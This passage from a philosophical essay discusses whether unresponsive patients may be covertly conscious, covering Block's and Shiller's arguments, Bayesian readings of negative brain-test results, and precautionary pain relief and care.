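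Block tries to solve this problem by inference to the best explanation, asking which theory makes the best sense of psychology and neuroscience together. One of his main examples is an experiment George Sperling published in 1960. Sperling showed people three rows of four letters for a twentieth of a second. They could name only about four letters, though they said they had seen all twelve. But when a tone indicated one row just after the letters vanished, they could name about three of its four letters. Since they did not know in advance which row Sperling would choose, they must have briefly retained most of the letters.

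According to Block, people experienced nearly all the letters but could hold only about four in the memory system used for reporting. Visual areas can briefly hold more information than this system, so activity in those areas would explain why people feel they saw more letters than they can name. If experience required access to each letter, their impression would be an illusion that needed a separate explanation.

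Block's explanation is simple and covers a lot of evidence, but there are other possible explanations for the experiment's results. People may have experienced a vague array of letter-like shapes, while the details remained unconscious until the tone drew attention to them. Phillips, who also disputes the usual view of blindsight, has argued that the tone may affect what people experience even though it sounds after the letters have disappeared.

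Even if Block is right about the letters, that doesn't show that a patient can have experiences without any access to them. Sperling's volunteers could have named any of the letters if he had chosen its row. Block also distinguishes what experience consists of from what causes it. Bananas need air and light to grow but aren't made of them. Access might similarly be necessary for experience without being part of it, in which case a patient who had lost all access would have lost experience too.

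### Experiences hidden from their owner

In *Hidden Qualia*, Shiller argues that healthy people may have experiences that they could never discover by introspection. He begins with experiences that are only partly hidden, such as the sound of an air conditioner during an absorbing lecture. Other experiences may be harder to notice, and he thinks it would be arbitrary to say that experiences can be hidden up to a certain point but no further. Many animals probably also have experiences without the concepts they would need to form beliefs about them.

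Shiller also gives reasons to think that people do have hidden experiences. Our eyes did not evolve to see ultraviolet light or very small objects, because our ancestors did not need to see them. Our ancestors probably did not need to know about everything they experienced either, so introspection is likely to have limits too. Hidden experiences could occur, for example, in the cerebellum, which processes information about balance and the position of the limbs. If so, we should not expect a woman born without a cerebellum to report that any experience is missing.

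Shiller describes five possible kinds of hidden experience and argues that we probably have at least one of them, even if each is fairly unlikely. Suppose, for illustration, that each has a 10% chance of existing. If the chances are independent, the probability of at least one is 1 − 0.9⁵, or about 41%. But they are unlikely to be independent, because none of the five exists if experience requires some connection with introspection. The probability of at least one could therefore be much closer to 10%.

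Critics usually reply that nobody could test such claims. In 2011 Michael Cohen and Daniel Dennett imagined an operation that disconnects the brain's colour area from the rest of the brain but leaves it working normally. The patient looks at a red apple and says that he sees no colour. Someone who believes that activity in the colour area is enough for experience must say that the patient is experiencing red, even though nothing the patient says or does supports this.

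Shiller could answer that scientists often accept things they cannot observe because a well-supported theory implies them. This is a fair answer if other evidence supports the theory. But a theory on which experience requires access can make the same predictions about everyone who is able to report, so successful predictions about those people cannot show which theory is right. We can then only compare how simple the theories are and how much they explain. This problem does not undermine Shiller's own conclusion, which is only that we should not rule out hidden experiences.

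### What a negative test result means

Doctors cannot wait for philosophers to settle this question, but they can use probability to avoid concluding too much from a test result. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a patient has a 0.5 prior probability of being aware, and that a test detects 60% of aware patients and never gives a positive result for an unaware one.

Of 100 such patients, 50 would be aware. The test would detect 30 of them and miss 20. All 50 unaware patients would also have a negative result, so 70 patients would have one altogether, and 20 of those 70 would be aware. A negative result therefore lowers the probability that the patient is aware from 0.5 to about 0.29. As an equation, this is

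P(aware | negative) = (0.5 × 0.4) / (0.5 × 0.4 + 0.5 × 1) ≈ 0.29

A positive result would make awareness certain, but only because the imagined test has no false positives. The following table shows what happens if we keep the 60% detection rate but change the other assumptions:

| Probability before the test | False positive rate | Probability after a positive result | Probability after a negative result |
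|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0% | 1 | 0.29 |
| 0.5 | 20% | 0.75 | 0.33 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.25 | 0.05 |

In the last row, a patient with a positive result is still more likely to be unaware than aware. This is why Gorenshtein and colleagues' results matter, particularly soon after a cardiac arrest, when many patients have very severe brain damage.

Detection rates are also uncertain. Bodien and colleagues' tests detected awareness in only 38% of people who could follow commands at the bedside. If the test in the first row had the same detection rate, a patient with a negative result would still have a 0.38 probability of being aware. Nobody knows whether the rate is similar in patients who cannot respond, because there is no independent way to find out which of them are aware.

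A second negative result would further lower the probability that a patient is conscious if she had failed the first time because she was drowsy, but it would add almost nothing if she had failed because she couldn't understand speech. Block points out that someone could have both locked-in syndrome and global aphasia. Such a person might be fully awake and in pain but would fail every test that depends on spoken instructions.

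### Conscious, but of what?

Even a clear positive result reveals little about the patient's life. A woman who can imagine tennis on request must understand some speech and concentrate for a while, but the result does not show whether she is in pain or knows where she is. In 2012 Owen asked Scott Routley, a Canadian man who had seemed vegetative for more than a decade, whether he was in pain. His brain activity indicated that he was not. Few patients can answer questions this way, so families and doctors usually have to guess.

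Healthy people are often bad at guessing how someone with a severe disability feels. In 1994 K. A. Gerhart and colleagues asked emergency staff to imagine having a severe spinal cord injury. Only 18% thought they would be glad to be alive, while 92% of people with such an injury said they were. In a survey published in 2011 by Marie-Aurélie Bruno and colleagues, 47 of 65 people with chronic locked-in syndrome said they were happy and 18 said they were unhappy. Those who had been locked in for longer were more likely to be happy.

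People imagining a disability tend to think about the moment of losing their abilities and to overlook how they might adapt. But the surveys may make life with these conditions look better than it is, because the unhappiest people may have died or declined to take part. People with locked-in syndrome can usually communicate and know that others realise they are conscious, whereas a patient with covert awareness may hear doctors discuss her as if she were absent and be unable to correct them. The man who told researchers about the conversations he had overheard still finds those memories traumatic. It would therefore be wrong to assume either that covertly aware patients are mostly happy or that their lives must be unbearable.

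Hawkins argues that doctors concentrate too much on physical pain and should also consider fear, loneliness and despair. A patient may be capable of some of these feelings but not others. Someone who cannot remember her accident or imagine next year may be frightened by a sudden noise but have no thoughts about the rest of her life.

### Pain relief and care

In 1994 an American task force of several medical societies declared that patients in a persistent vegetative state were "unaware and insensate" and could not consciously feel pain. Later studies of covert awareness make it unsafe to apply that conclusion to everyone with the diagnosis. Hawkins recommends that doctors strongly consider pain relief for all patients with disorders of consciousness, including those who have failed a brain test.

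Precaution is reasonable here because leaving an aware patient in pain is much worse than the side effects of treating her unnecessarily. Suppose it is ten times as bad. Treatment would then be worthwhile whenever the probability that she feels pain is above 0.1. If every aware patient could feel pain, that probability would still be well above 0.1 after a negative result on the imagined test. However, strong painkillers can make patients drowsy, which may slow their rehabilitation and hide signs of awareness, so doctors need to review the dose as the patient's condition changes.

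In *The Edge of Sentience* (2024), the philosopher Jonathan Birch argues more generally that if there is a realistic possibility, based on evidence, that someone can feel, we have a duty to consider precautions against causing them needless suffering. On this view, doctors should not assume that any patient with a prolonged disorder of consciousness is incapable of experience. Birch also thinks that precautions should be proportionate to the risk, and that the public should help decide what is proportionate because the decision involves values as well as science.

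On this approach, a surgeon should give a child with hydranencephaly proper anaesthesia without waiting for Merker and his critics to settle their dispute. Nurses should explain what they are about to do before they move an unresponsive patient, and relatives have good reason to talk to her. These measures have little downside if she is unaware. Hawkins cites studies in which patients who heard familiar voices or stories about their own lives showed more brain activity, and in some cases recovered better.

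Matthew Braddock goes further with what he calls precautionary personhood. He argues that doctors who are unsure whether a patient is conscious should treat her as a conscious person, because denying personhood to someone who is conscious is worse than granting it to someone who isn't. This is a good rule for how staff speak to patients and protect their privacy, but it cannot settle whether to keep a patient alive. If she is aware, ending treatment could deprive her of a recovery or of a life she values, but continuing it could prolong suffering that nobody can see. Birch likewise does not think that presuming a patient can feel means that living longer is always in her interests.

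Doctors often have to decide whether to withdraw life support before they have much evidence. McDonough cites research suggesting that 70% of deaths from traumatic brain injury in intensive care follow the withdrawal of life support, often within three days, which is too soon to see how well many patients might recover. Even a working brain-computer interface would not immediately let patients decide for themselves, because they tire easily and may be able to answer only yes or no. But a patient who can do that reliably could tell doctors whether a painkiller was working.
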